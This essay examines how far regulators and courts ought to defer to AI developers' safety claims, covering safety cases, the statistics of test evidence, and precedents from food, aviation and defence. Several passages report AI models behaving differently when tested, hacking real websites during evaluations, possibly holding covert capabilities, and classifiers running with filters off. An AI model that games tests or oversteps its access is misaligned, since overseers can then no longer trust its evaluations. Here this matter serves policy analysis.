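# How Much Deference Regulators and Courts Should Give to AI Developers' Safety Claims

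## Who defers to whom, and what deference means

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies publish safety claims, which are statements that a model, or a way of using it, carries acceptably low risk. Officials and judges sometimes have to act on these claims, though they know far less about the models than the developers do. How much they should rely on the claims is partly a question about AI, but it is also an old question in administrative law, the field that governs what agencies may decide and how courts review their decisions.

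Suppose a developer says its new model gives no meaningful help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon, and a statute forbids release until an official at a regulatory agency approves the model. The official has to decide whether to believe the developer. If the losing side sues, a judge will review the official's decision.

Real claims are more hedged. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave "limited" help to people who otherwise could not develop chemical or biological weapons, while noting some uncertainty. In September it published the system card for a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.1. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, abilities and risks.) Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons,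 so it assumed that the model does and relied on safeguards, such as classifiers that screen use in real time. It was firmer about novel weapons, concluding that the model cannot replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

That claim about novel weapons is a good test case because Anthropic's published evidence on it is mixed. Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, and no expert has yet scored any model at 4, the level of a world-leading expert. But Anthropic also reported an exercise in which biologists, paired with specialists in language models, had to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists'. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure, and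 seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Although the exercise tested crop defense rather than weapon design, and having a PhD does not make a specialist a world-leading expert, a cautious official could still read the result as a warning.

### Three relationships

No general doctrine fixes how far an official must trust a company she regulates, and she may trust it very little. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for all customers. The government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern, according to the Anthropic statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way around the safeguards on certain cybersecurity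 tasks and called the issue narrow, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig recounted in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The officials were evidently unwilling to take the safeguards on trust. The department lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, the German broadcaster DW reported.

A judge reviewing a regulator's decision asks whether the regulator acted lawfully and reasonably on the record, meaning the documents and evidence the agency had when it decided. The judge does not normally ask whether the model can help make a weapon, so upholding an approval is not a finding that the model is safe.

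How much a court defers to the developer also matters, most of all when no agency stands between them. If someone harmed by a model sues the developer, the developer is a party to the case, and its system card is evidence that the other side can challenge.

People who don't distinguish a regulator's deference to a developer from a court's deference to a regulator can miss how the two compound. If an official approves a model mainly because the developer vouches for its safety, and a judge upholds the approval mainly because the agency knows the field, the developer's claim has passed two checks without anyone outside the company testing it.

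### Same evidence, different outcome

Deference means giving another body's judgment more weight than one's own check of its reasons would support, because of who made the judgment or how it was made. An official who approves a model because she finds the expert scores convincing agrees with the developer but does not defer to it. She defers if she finds the scores inconclusive and approves the model anyway, on the ground that the developer knows its own model best. Without deference, she might well refuse on the same evidence.

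The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. Suppose the official has read everything and thinks the two sides are evenly matched. She must refuse the release if the statute requires the developer to prove that the model is safe, but allow it if the statute requires the agency to prove that the model is dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) puts the burden on the developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the paper starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise.

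Whether an official can accept a claim also depends on the standard of proof, which is how sure she must be that the claim is true. If she thinks it is 60% likely to be true, she can accept it when the law requires only that it be more likely than not, but probably not when the law requires clear and convincing evidence.

The standard of review applies later, in court, and determines how closely a judge examines an official's decision. Suppose the official refuses approval, and the judge, reading the same file, would have granted it. A judge who decides afresh will overturn the refusal, while one who may only check that it was reasonable will probably leave it alone. The same is true of an approval that the judge thinks reckless. Light review therefore favors whatever the official decided, whether that was to approve or to refuse.

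### The scale of review

The main US rules are in section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2014). The table lists the usual standards of review, from closest to lightest, and applies each to an official who refused approval on the mixed evidence above.

| Standard | The judge's question | Likely fate of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
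| De novo review | What is the right answer? | It falls if the judge finds the developer's evidence stronger |
| Skidmore weight | What is the right answer, once the agency's view has the weight that its quality earns? | A careful and consistent agency view may tip a close question |
| Substantial evidence | Could a reasonable person reach this finding on this record? | It probably stands, since the crop exercise gives it some support |
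| Arbitrary-and-capricious review | Was the decision reasonable, and did the agency reasonably explain it? | It stands if the official dealt with the expert scores and gave her reasons |

The ladder simplifies the law. Under section 706, a court decides questions of law for itself but retries the facts only where they are "subject to trial de novo", which is rare. The substantial-evidence test applies to formal agency hearings. Arbitrary-and-capricious review covers most other decisions, probably including the one in the example, and has a demanding form known as hard-look review. Many judges see little difference between the substantial-evidence and arbitrary-and-capricious tests when deciding whether the facts support a decision. A court can also compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", which would matter to a developer whose application went unanswered.

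Skidmore weight is hard to place on this scale because a judge who gives weight to an agency's view still makes up his own mind, usually about what a statute means. It comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Skidmore v. Swift & Co* (1944), in which seven employees of a meatpacking plant sought overtime pay for nights spent on call in or near the company's fire hall, where alarms were rare. The federal Administrator who enforced the wage law had published his views on waiting time. He thought that the men's sleeping and eating hours did not count as work, but that the rest of their time on call did. No statute specified how much weight courts should give his opinion.

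Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Court, held that the Administrator's opinions did not bind judges but could guide them. Suppose that the statute in the weapons example bars models that give "meaningful help", and that the agency has published guidance on what those words cover. On Jackson's test, the weight of the guidance would depend on:

- "the thoroughness evident in its consideration", so that a long study of how weapons projects fail would count for more than a page written in a week;
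- "the validity of its reasoning", which the judge can check for himself;
- "its consistency with earlier and later pronouncements", which would suffer if the agency had read the words differently for last year's models;
- "all those factors which give it power to persuade, if lacking power to control".

That last item leaves the list open. It also means that the weight can be zero. In *Scalia v. State* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered each factor and found that none made the Labor Secretary's reading of a statute the better one. In *Skidmore* itself, the Administrator's view did not settle the case. The Court sent it back because the trial judge had wrongly believed that waiting could not count as work.

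### Why agencies get deference and developers do not

Courts have four main reasons for deferring to agencies, and the most important is delegation. If Congress has given a decision to an agency, a judge who substitutes their own view overrides Congress as well as the agency. Delegation has become more important since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that courts no longer have to defer to agencies on what statutes mean. Sohoni explains in *Chevron's Legacy* (2025) that courts must still respect a delegation while making sure that the agency stays within it. Congress doesn't have to use any particular wording to delegate.

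Accountability is another reason for courts to defer to agencies. Agency heads answer to the president and to congressional committees, and they face the press and the people they regulate. Voters who think an agency is too relaxed about biological weapons have a way to change it, though a slow one, which they don't have with a federal judge who has life tenure.

Deference also depends on procedure. An agency usually has to accept evidence from outsiders, keep a record and give reasons. In 1944, the U.S. Supreme Court treated this as a matter of degree when it said that an agency administrator's views deserved respect even though he had held no adversary hearings.

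The remaining reason is expertise. Jackson pointed to the Administrator's specialized experience and to investigations broader than a judge is likely to see in a single case.

Of these, a developer has only expertise. Congress has not delegated to Anthropic the decision of how much biological risk the public should bear. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of the company's directors, but the public does not elect the trustees. Anthropic also largely controls its own procedure. It wrote the threshold for novel weapons, ran most of the tests in-house, and then found that its model did not reach the threshold.

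A developer also has money at stake. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its biology and cybersecurity safeguards allow it to offer Fable 5.2 to all users, so general sale depends on the claim that the safeguards work. The company charges $8 per million input tokens (small chunks of text) and $40 per million output tokens. The claim may still be true, and Anthropic restricted some biology uses of Mythos 5.1 even after concluding that the model was below the threshold. But a judge has the usual reason to be wary of a party that profits when its claim is accepted.

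No doctrine entitles a developer to a court's deference on whether its model is safe. The closest doctrine is probably the business judgment rule, under which courts seldom second-guess company directors. That rule shields directors from claims that they ran the company badly, but it does not require a court to accept the company's view of the danger to outsiders. A judge may still give weight to a system card, as to any other evidence, if its reasoning is convincing.

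### What if only the developer knows?

A serious reply is that Jackson respected the Administrator because the Administrator had seen more than a judge would, and by that measure a frontier developer deserves more respect than any agency. According to passages quoted in Turner (2026), *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether GPT-6.2 could predict the outcome of biology experiments. Outsiders cannot rerun that test without the data. Developers also watch how people use their models. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. An official who gives such a company's judgment no weight still needs her own way to check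 its claims, and without one she may have only a guess.

However, this reply is weaker than it seems. If only one party holds the facts, that is a reason to make it produce them, and courts often consider who has the evidence when they decide who must prove what. Developers also choose to keep some of the facts secret. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and found all of them weak on examples of test material and details of test conditions. Some test material is too dangerous to publish, but a developer could show it to an official in confidence.

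Independent evaluators, outside bodies that test models or check a developer's safety practices, can narrow the gap further. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed, on the public evidence, that the model probably fell short of the novel-weapons threshold. But the reviewers objected that the finding relied on subjective grades from perhaps fewer than ten experts. They also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the human competitors had two to ten times its resources. Anthropic had given outside parties a near-final version of the model to examine for other risks, but it disclosed no such check for chemical and biological ones. The reviewers argued that an outside assessor could reach its own conclusion if it had the non-public data and answers to follow-up questions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a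 safety report on a rival model, has a section on independent external testing for chemical and biological risks.

Outsiders can learn some things about a model without special access. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes putting the same 542 biology prompts to released models at regular intervals. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%, a change that a system card published at launch could not have recorded. Such tests show how a released model responds, but they show much less about what it could do without its safeguards. To find that out, an official still needs the developer's cooperation.

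A safety claim is also partly a value judgment, since it includes the word "acceptably". When Anthropic found in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 was also below the novel-weapons threshold, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but asked what result would have changed it. Graders had estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the test teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Would 30 days have crossed the threshold? Anthropic's scientists are well placed to measure the number of days, but their expertise gives them no special authority over how many are too many, because the people who would bear the risk are mostly outside the company.

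## What a developer's safety case contains and how much it can prove

In a safety case, the developer has to explain why its evidence shows that the model is safe enough. A system card can report hundreds of test results without that explanation, leaving an official to work it out. Buhl and colleagues insist that neither a collection of relevant information nor a checklist of good practices is enough. A developer could follow every practice on the list and still release something dangerous.

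### Taking one apart

A safety case supports a single top claim, for instance that a model poses no unacceptable risk when anyone with a free account can use it through the developer's servers. The top claim rests on sub-claims and should be true if they all are. The sub-claims rest on evidence, such as test results, expert opinions and records of what the developer did. The argument is the reasoning that connects these layers. The developer also has to state its assumptions and the conditions of use that the case covers, because tests of a monitored chatbot may be no evidence about the same model running unmonitored on somebody else's computers.

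Buhl and colleagues sketched an illustrative safety case for an imaginary model. Its top claim is that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The sub-claims are that the model stays below a series of "red lines", each marking a dangerous ability. The evidence includes a consultation with experts on where to draw the lines, the results of capability tests and a report by outside testers. The case expires if the model's abilities grow past a set margin, either because users find better ways of prompting it or because the developer trains it further, and the developer must then write a new one. Buhl and colleagues did not claim that a case like this would be sound even for near-term systems.

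*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), the other founding paper, puts more weight on the order of the work. Under its approach, the developer first defines the system and the decision at hand, then lists the outcomes it must rule out and justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model. It next assesses the parts of the system one at a time, and then how parts that are harmless alone could do harm together.

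Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) has most of these parts, though it covers all of the company's models rather than one. It assesses four threats. It rates as "very low but not negligible" both the risk that a model sabotages an organization that relies on it and the risk that people with few resources use a model to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rates the risk from models that automate research as "very low". For novel weapons, the rating is "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

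The table rearranges Anthropic's summary of the known-weapons threat into the form of a safety case.

| Part | Known chemical and biological weapons, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The risk is very low but not negligible |
| Sub-claims | Safeguards prevent dangerous use of Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's strongest model; the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 needs fewer of them; outsiders cannot steal the models |
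| Argument | Opus 4.6 knows a great deal of biology and chemistry, so safety depends on the safeguards |
| Evidence | Tests of both models' knowledge; attacks on the classifiers by paid outsiders and others; searches for widely available ways around them |
| Assumption | The classifiers run wherever someone could misuse the model |
| Conditions of use | Opus 4.6 runs under enhanced protections; staff vet users before exempting them from the classifiers |

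Anthropic acknowledged that it could not show several things. It called novel weapons an inherently uncertain threat, and said it knew less about how outsiders used Opus 4.6 than about how its own staff did. It also wanted new ways to measure research ability because models were becoming too capable for the existing tests.

The assumption in the table was false, and none of those admissions covered it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but it conceded that in February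 it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and it raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. An official could have rerun every test of the classifiers without finding this problem, because the tests showed how well the classifiers worked, not where they ran.

### Inability, safeguards and trust

A developer can argue that its model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model will reliably behave safely even when it could do harm. Clymer and colleagues call these inability, control and trustworthiness arguments, and they expect developers to move from one to the next as models improve. Anthropic's February report already contains all three.

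An inability argument begins with a red team, people who play the attacker, listing the ways a user or the model itself could bring about the catastrophe. The red team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plans either. The developer trains the model on those tasks, for example with human demonstrations, and the model must still fail. The developer also has to show that the red team was about as good at finding routes to harm as the model's users will be. That is probably the hardest step, because users keep building software around the model that makes it more capable, and no red team will find the best version.

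Anthropic relied on inability arguments for novel weapons and automated research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section on automated research with access to some non-public material. It concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported its verdict that the risk was "very low". But METR had accepted the main conclusion of an earlier pilot report on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's Sam Bowman recalled in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that METR disputed some details of the pilot but agreed that the risk was very low.

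Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability is also getting harder. Anthropic (2023) keeps a public log of changes to its safety framework, its published rules for assessing and reducing severe risks. In the February 10, 2026 entry, the company concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

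What a safety case proves also depends heavily on where the developer sets its threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover a model that could "significantly help" dangerous actors. Since May 2026 it has covered only a model that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models may give relevant actors significant help while falling short of the new threshold, The Next Web reported. Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the danger it has in mind, which may well be right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought substitution was a reasonable scenario to put first but worried about considering nothing else. "Below the threshold" meant something different in August than in February, and an official who read only the verdict would miss the change. Buhl and colleagues would require the developer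 to defend the threshold itself by explaining why a model just below it is safe enough to release.

Once a model has enough knowledge to be dangerous, the developer has to base its safety case on safeguards, as Anthropic did for known weapons. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to assume that some users will try the best strategy available to them. The red team then tries to get past the safeguards, and the developer must again show that its red team is as capable as real attackers.

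Anthropic's case on sabotage relied partly on the trustworthiness of Opus 4.6. The company uses the model heavily for its own coding, where a model with bad intentions would have plenty of opportunities for sabotage. Anthropic pointed to monitoring, but it also did not believe that Opus 4.6 had dangerous, coherent goals or was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. This kind of argument works only if good behavior in tests carries over to untested situations. Clymer and colleagues suggested that developers could support that step by showing that the model is not merely waiting for a good moment to misbehave, or by showing from its internal workings that it regards its own actions as harmless. In 2024, they thought both would probably need fundamental research advances. They also described a later stage at which humans would rely on trusted AI advisers to judge whether other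 AI systems are safe, which would give officials another party to defer to.

As models become more capable, developers will no longer be able to use the safety arguments that are easiest to test. Buhl and colleagues pointed out that developers will come to depend on less proven arguments when the stakes are higher.

### What 300 clean trials rule out

Whatever argument a safety case makes, much of its evidence consists of tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts to get weapons advice past a developer's safeguards, and the safeguards stop every one. They could still fail at a rate too low to show up in 300 attempts.

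Let p be the chance that the safeguards fail on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which such a clean run would be only 5% likely, and to treat anything higher as ruled out with 95% confidence:

- set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05;
- take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3;
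- since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n.

If a safeguard has no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. Safeguards that fail once in every 1,000 attempts would still pass this test about three times out of four, and if people made 100,000 attempts a year, about 100 would succeed.

By the same arithmetic, a developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure to support the one-in-ten-million target from trials alone. Because the target is a chance per year, each trial would have to be a year of operation. A developer that claims a number like that must be relying mostly on its argument and assumptions rather than on its tests.

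Real investigations also rely on small samples. To check whether anyone had exploited the contractor gap, Anthropic had a model search the conversations for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and, by subtraction, 378 from deliberate red-teaming. According to The Next Web, staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. If those 30 came from the 378 and were all harmless, the other red-teaming transcripts could still include more than 30 harmful ones. This matters because Anthropic thought a dangerous person could probably have got in by getting hired as a red-teamer. Misuse on that scale doesn't seem likely, but the sample is only weak evidence against it.

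Even the 1% figure assumes that the trials are independent, and in AI tests they often aren't. A set of 300 prompts may be only 10 ideas, each reworded 30 times. If all the rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the developer has in effect run 10 trials, and the bound rises to about 26%.

The tests also have to resemble real use. Clymer and colleagues give the example of evaluators who put less effort into finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) than the model's users do collectively. A failure rate is also a poor measure of jailbreak risk, because once someone posts a working jailbreak online, thousands of people can use it, and the rate measured the week before is of little use.

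Developers can also miss rare failures, either because they run too few tests or because they don't notice the failures when they happen. In one set of Anthropic's evaluations, according to Mowshowitz, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. If each incident was a single run, that is about one run in 47,000, and a test of 300 runs would miss the problem more than 99% of the time. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic noticed the incidents only when it went back through its records after similar trouble at OpenAI, so until then it would have counted no failures.

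Test results support a safety case only if the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, and this is the condition that worries AI researchers most. Buhl and colleagues warned that systems may strategically change their behavior to pass. If a model can recognize a test, going from 300 clean trials to 3,000 adds almost no evidence about its behavior elsewhere, because every trial measures how it behaves when it thinks someone is checking. Models can also be wrong, or at least appear to be wrong, about which situation they are in. Anthropic reported that one of its models repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while acting on the real internet.

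### Four sub-claims at 95%

A safety case usually needs several sub-claims to be true at once. Clymer and colleagues let the developer attach a probability to each claim and combine them into an overall estimate. Suppose a case depends on these four:

- the tests brought out everything the model can do;
- the classifiers run on all traffic;
- nobody can steal the model;
- users will not find a much better attack than the red team did.

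An official who is 95% sure of each of four sub-claims, and who thinks they are independent, should be only about 81% (0.95⁴) sure that all four are true. With ten such sub-claims, she should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true. To be 95% sure of all four, she would need to be almost 99% sure of each.

Whether 81% is enough depends on the standard of proof. The remaining 19% is the chance that at least one supporting claim does not hold, which is different from the chance of a catastrophe because the top claim can still be true. For example, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on all traffic, but as far as the company can tell, nobody used the gap to build a weapon.

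If each of the four sub-claims is 95% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold ranges from 80%, if no two ever fail together, to 95%, if they always fail together. Shared causes of failure matter more when a developer argues that several safeguards back each other up. Suppose that blocking misses 5% of dangerous requests and that a later review of the logs misses 5% of those. If the two fail independently, only one dangerous request in 400 escapes both. But The Next Web reported that a single internal setting on the contractor platforms had turned off both blocking and logging, so neither safeguard caught anything.

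Claims in a safety case can also fail together because they depend on the same claim. Much of Anthropic's August case on misalignment rested on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to plan and act without leaving traces the company would detect. As Mowshowitz noted, Anthropic conceded that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Mowshowitz thought the claim was probably true for now, though he was skeptical of some of the evidence for it. An official can't be more confident in the whole case than she is in that one claim, however many other claims Anthropic includes.

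It is also hard to say how a developer would arrive at the 95% figure. It can measure how often its classifiers miss a prompt, but it can't measure the probability that its red team thought of everything. Buhl and colleagues note that developers can rarely prove a claim outright, because further facts may override the evidence for it. Safety engineers call these facts defeaters. For example, the fact that classifiers are turned off for contractors would be a defeater for the claim that they block weapons questions. Some engineers have developed methods that model the resulting uncertainty explicitly. An official will probably learn more by asking a developer which defeaters it looked for, and how, than by asking for a more precise probability.

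Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a rough adjustment of this kind in August, when it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web added that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Senior people at Anthropic had argued for each rating. Adjusting for uncertainty seems right, but since both ratings are words, an outsider cannot tell how large the adjustment was.

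### The objection from safety engineering

AI researchers took the idea of a safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but some people who know those industries think the researchers left out most of it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) comes from the University of York, which has a long tradition of work on safety cases. Its main criticism is that, in the AI literature, developers look for problems only after finishing a model, and treat the model as safe to release if they find none. Aircraft makers also test their engines, for example against bird strikes, but those tests are one step among many, and an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design.

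They want the developer to start the safety case much earlier, by listing the hazards before training. The developer would then remove the hazards it can, reduce the others, and keep a log showing who is responsible for each. Some risk will always remain, and a named person or body has to accept it. In their example, the training data contain information relevant to weapons, and the dataset is too large for the developer to remove all of that information. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and records the remaining risk. The case stays open until the developer retires the model.

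Feakins and colleagues also make some narrower criticisms. One published template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough. Clymer and colleagues had proposed that officials read a "risk case", arguing that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that industry authorities, including the British Ministry of Defence, have already reviewed and rejected risk cases. Lawyers may be slower to abandon the idea, since courts depend on opposing sides to find flaws in each other's arguments.

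The main complaint applies fairly well to Clymer and colleagues, who chose to focus on deployment decisions, although they also wanted auditors to keep checking a safety case and to revoke approval if it no longer held. It applies less well to Buhl and colleagues, who described a document that the developer begins while building the model and updates after release. The York authors acknowledge this but find the treatment brief.

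AI developers rely heavily on tests because they cannot yet explain why a model refuses a request the way an engineer can explain why a turbine blade will survive a bird strike. A complete record of their design decisions would therefore show that they took care, but not what the model will do. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, since they expect many of their field's quantitative methods to be hard to apply to frontier AI.

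The events of 2026 still mostly support them. The contractor gap was a fault in the company's operations that no test of the model would have revealed, but a log of where each safeguard runs might have. Anthropic reported in April that while developing another model, Mythos Preview, it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed significant risks at that model's level of ability, but it judged that its processes were not rigorous enough for more capable models.

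Other critics doubt that safety cases are worth having. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that they are bad for clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues objected that, under a British military standard, evaluators can stop testing once they have confirmed one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risks throughout development, and that British military practice requires checks for as long as a system is in service. But they share the critics' fear of what engineers call "paper safety", in which a document exists to approve a decision already made. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues told developers to start writing safety cases at once, because doing so will improve the methods, but advised decision-makers not to rely on them until the methods are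 more robust.

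## What happened when regulators relied on companies' own safety findings

Regulators outside AI have relied on companies' safety findings for decades, and investigators have reconstructed some of the worst results in detail. The arrangements differ mainly in how much the regulator checks for itself, and the table lists them from least checking to most.

| Arrangement | Who makes the safety finding | What the regulator examines |
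|---|---|---|
| Food ingredients in the United States | The company | Nothing, unless the company chooses to send a notice |
| Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft | The manufacturer and a defense ministry team | In theory the whole safety case, in practice very little of it |
| The Boeing 737 MAX | Mostly Boeing employees acting for the regulator | The parts the regulator keeps for itself |
| British offshore oil platforms | The operator | The safety case and the platform |
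| New drugs in the United States | The regulator | The raw data from the company's trials |

### Ingredients the regulator may never hear about

A company that wants to put a new additive in American food normally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But a 1958 law exempts substances, such as salt and vinegar, that qualified experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS) for their intended use. The FDA lets a company decide for itself whether its ingredient qualifies. The company may send the agency a notice explaining its reasoning, but it can also start selling the ingredient without telling anyone.

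Even a company that sends the FDA a notice can ask the agency to stop evaluating the notice if reviewers raise problems. The company can then keep relying on its own conclusion that the ingredient is safe unless the FDA takes action against the ingredient.

Neltner and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe*, examined 451 notices that companies chose to send to the FDA between 1997 and 2012, so the study doesn't cover safety findings that companies kept to themselves. An employee of the manufacturer made the safety finding in 22% of the notices, and an employee of a consulting firm picked by the manufacturer made it in another 13%. In the rest, a panel of experts chosen by the manufacturer or its consultant made the finding.

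In 2022 the meal company Daily Harvest recalled a lentil dish after customers fell ill. The FDA received 393 reports of illness, including 133 hospitalizations, and the company identified an ingredient called tara flour as the cause. In 2024, about two years after the illnesses, the FDA concluded that tara flour was not generally recognized as safe (GRAS).

Most ingredients that companies have cleared for themselves are probably harmless, but the FDA has no complete list of them and so can't tell how often the companies are wrong. In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the agency to explore ending companies' ability to clear ingredients without notifying it, and that September the government's regulatory agenda listed a proposal to make notices mandatory. A proposal has to go through public comment before it becomes binding, so at the start of 2026 companies could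 still clear ingredients without notice. Requiring notice would also be much weaker than requiring approval. Companies would have to tell the FDA that an ingredient exists and why they think it is safe, which is roughly the information a system card gives about an AI model.

### A safety case that nobody read

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with the defense technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the passages of the official review quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. On paper, this was a much stricter arrangement than GRAS, because two organizations besides the manufacturer had a duty to look at the work.

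Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the review, found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had planned its part badly and rushed it. The company had to identify and assess the hazards, but it left 40% of them "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Some hazards carried both labels, including the risk of fire around a hot-air duct, which was the critical hazard in the loss of the aircraft.

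At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task, although an official who opened the reports could have seen that much of the analysis was unfinished. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading the reports, and the ministry's team did not read them carefully. The review traced much of this to the organizations' shared belief that the Nimrod was already known to be safe, because it had flown for more than 30 years, and that the safety case was there only to document this.

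In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems later accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. In *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's decision to accept 80 of 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases. He had not asked the ministry to abandon safety cases. According to *The folly of 'paper safety'*, by the consultancy Risktec, he wanted them to be shorter, easier to understand and "home-grown", and proposed calling them risk cases.

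### How Boeing came to approve its own software

Unlike the Nimrod's reviewers, the officials who certified the Boeing 737 MAX examined some of the evidence themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new airliner, but the law lets it delegate parts of that work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these employees, called authorized representatives, decided on the FAA's behalf whether the company's designs met the rules.

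Delegating safety findings to aircraft manufacturers had a good record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, noted that most aviation authorities delegate and that only one US airline passenger had died in more than ten years. Officials in 2016 had better grounds for trusting Boeing than any official has yet had for trusting an AI developer.

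The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilot. On each flight, MCAS used only one of the plane's two sensors that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.

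The most detailed account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote from some 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. It shows that the FAA gave up its own review in stages. By November 2016, the agency had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had at first kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016, it accepted one and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017, it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, but also delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the plane that March.

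MCAS had meanwhile become much more powerful. The original version worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees. It could also act repeatedly. An earlier MCAS that Boeing had built for a military tanker used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation.

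Within hours of that approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

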